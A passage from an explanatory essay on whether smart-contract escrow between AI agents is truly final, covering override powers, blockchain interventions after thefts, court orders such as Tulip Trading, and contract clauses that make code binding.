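If someone can override a smart contract, the parties ultimately depend on whoever holds that power, and on any court that can give that person orders, rather than on the code. If nobody can override it, errors remain uncorrected, as they have for the owners of the Parity wallets.

It isn't always obvious in advance whether a network's code can be overridden. Ethereum's users made an exception for The DAO, which held about 15% of all ether, but not for the Parity wallets, which held about half a percent. Other differences mattered too, including how bitter the first split had been, but people are presumably more willing to change a network's rules when many of them have money at stake. Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, changed its software to recover only $9 million after a theft from an exchange called Balancer.

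An override is worth having if it saves users more money, on average, than its misuse loses them. As a rough example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw or a thief takes all the money in an escrow program, and an override would recover a quarter of it, as in the KelpDAO case. The override then saves an average of 0.25% of the money. If misuse would lose users everything, the override helps them only if the chance of misuse is below 0.25%. If it recovered almost three-quarters of the money, as Sui's validators did, that limit would rise to about 0.7%. Nobody knows the true chance of misuse, but thieves have often obtained the keys that control such powers.

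Limits on the power can reduce that chance. For example, the holders might be able to freeze money but never choose who gets it, and a freeze might end after 30 days unless a vote or a court extends it. Someone who stole their keys could then delay payment but couldn't take the money. Rules that the code doesn't enforce, such as published criteria for emergencies, are weaker, but they let users see when the holders have broken them.

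Where no override exists, a court might order someone to create one. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal allowed the company Tulip Trading to argue that bitcoin's developers had a duty to write code restoring its access to coins it said it had lost to hackers. The company dropped the claim before trial, so the question remains undecided. Even if developers have such a duty, they can only offer new software, which the people who run the network would have to install.

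### Agents that chose code to avoid courts

Suppose the two agents in the labelling order picked a smart contract because neither company wanted to deal with a court. Before relying on the result, they would need to know who else could reverse it. Reading the escrow program answers only part of this question, because there are several places where a person could step in:

- **The program.** Its owner may be able to replace the code, as Oasis could.
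- **The token.** The company that issues a stablecoin may be able to freeze it, even inside a program that nobody can change.
- **The blockchain.** Validators or a council may be able to block a transfer or move the money themselves.
- **The principal.** A court can order the seller to repay $99 from its bank account and leave the blockchain alone.

The last of these is the hardest to escape. Every override described above was a response to a theft by someone the victims couldn't simply sue. In an ordinary dispute between two identified companies, a judge can leave the program unchanged, and a defendant who ignores the judgment can lose other property. So courts still have a role in deals between AI agents, but code changes which side has to sue, because the money has already moved and the loser must try to recover it.

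For a $100 order, that may be enough to make the code final in practice. No council will meet over $99 when the smallest intervention described here was for $9 million, and a lawsuit isn't worth filing either. The largest pools of money therefore have the best chance of an exception. A shared program that held escrow for a million agents might prompt an intervention, but that intervention could also freeze the money of agents whose orders had gone well.

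The parties can decide how final they want the code to be. Buyers and sellers of businesses often agree to let an accountant settle the price, and to be bound by the figure unless it contains an obvious error. Two agents could similarly agree that the program's result stands unless it plainly contradicts the price in a text file whose hash both have signed. That would deal with the misplaced decimal point without letting either side reopen an argument about vans. They could leave out the exception if certainty matters more to them. But courts generally won't let a party excuse itself in advance from its own fraud, so even a clause making the code final "in all circumstances" wouldn't protect a party that commits fraud.

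### Cases that could decide it

The appeal over Eisenberg's acquittal could remove one of the better precedents for "code is law". If prosecutors win, a project's user guide and the ordinary meaning of its button labels may count as part of what users promise. If Eisenberg wins, companies will have a strong reason to give their programs written terms. Either way, the ruling will be about criminal fraud, while most disputes between agents will be about failed agreements.

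A more useful test would be a civil case between two companies whose agents had signed a clause making the code final, after which an obvious bug greatly overpaid one company. The court would have to decide whether a party can consent to errors it doesn't know about. If the court let the payment stand, the first premise would be sound for parties who word their contracts carefully. If it ordered repayment, agents could still use code to settle deals quickly, but not to stop a court from reversing the result.

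Operators could supply the missing evidence about their powers by publishing the requests they refuse as well as the freezes they carry out. A record of intervening only in large, confirmed thefts would suggest that ordinary contracts are safe from interference. A council like Arbitrum's will face a harder decision when a court orders it to reverse a payment in a commercial dispute that involves no theft, and it must choose whether to obey.
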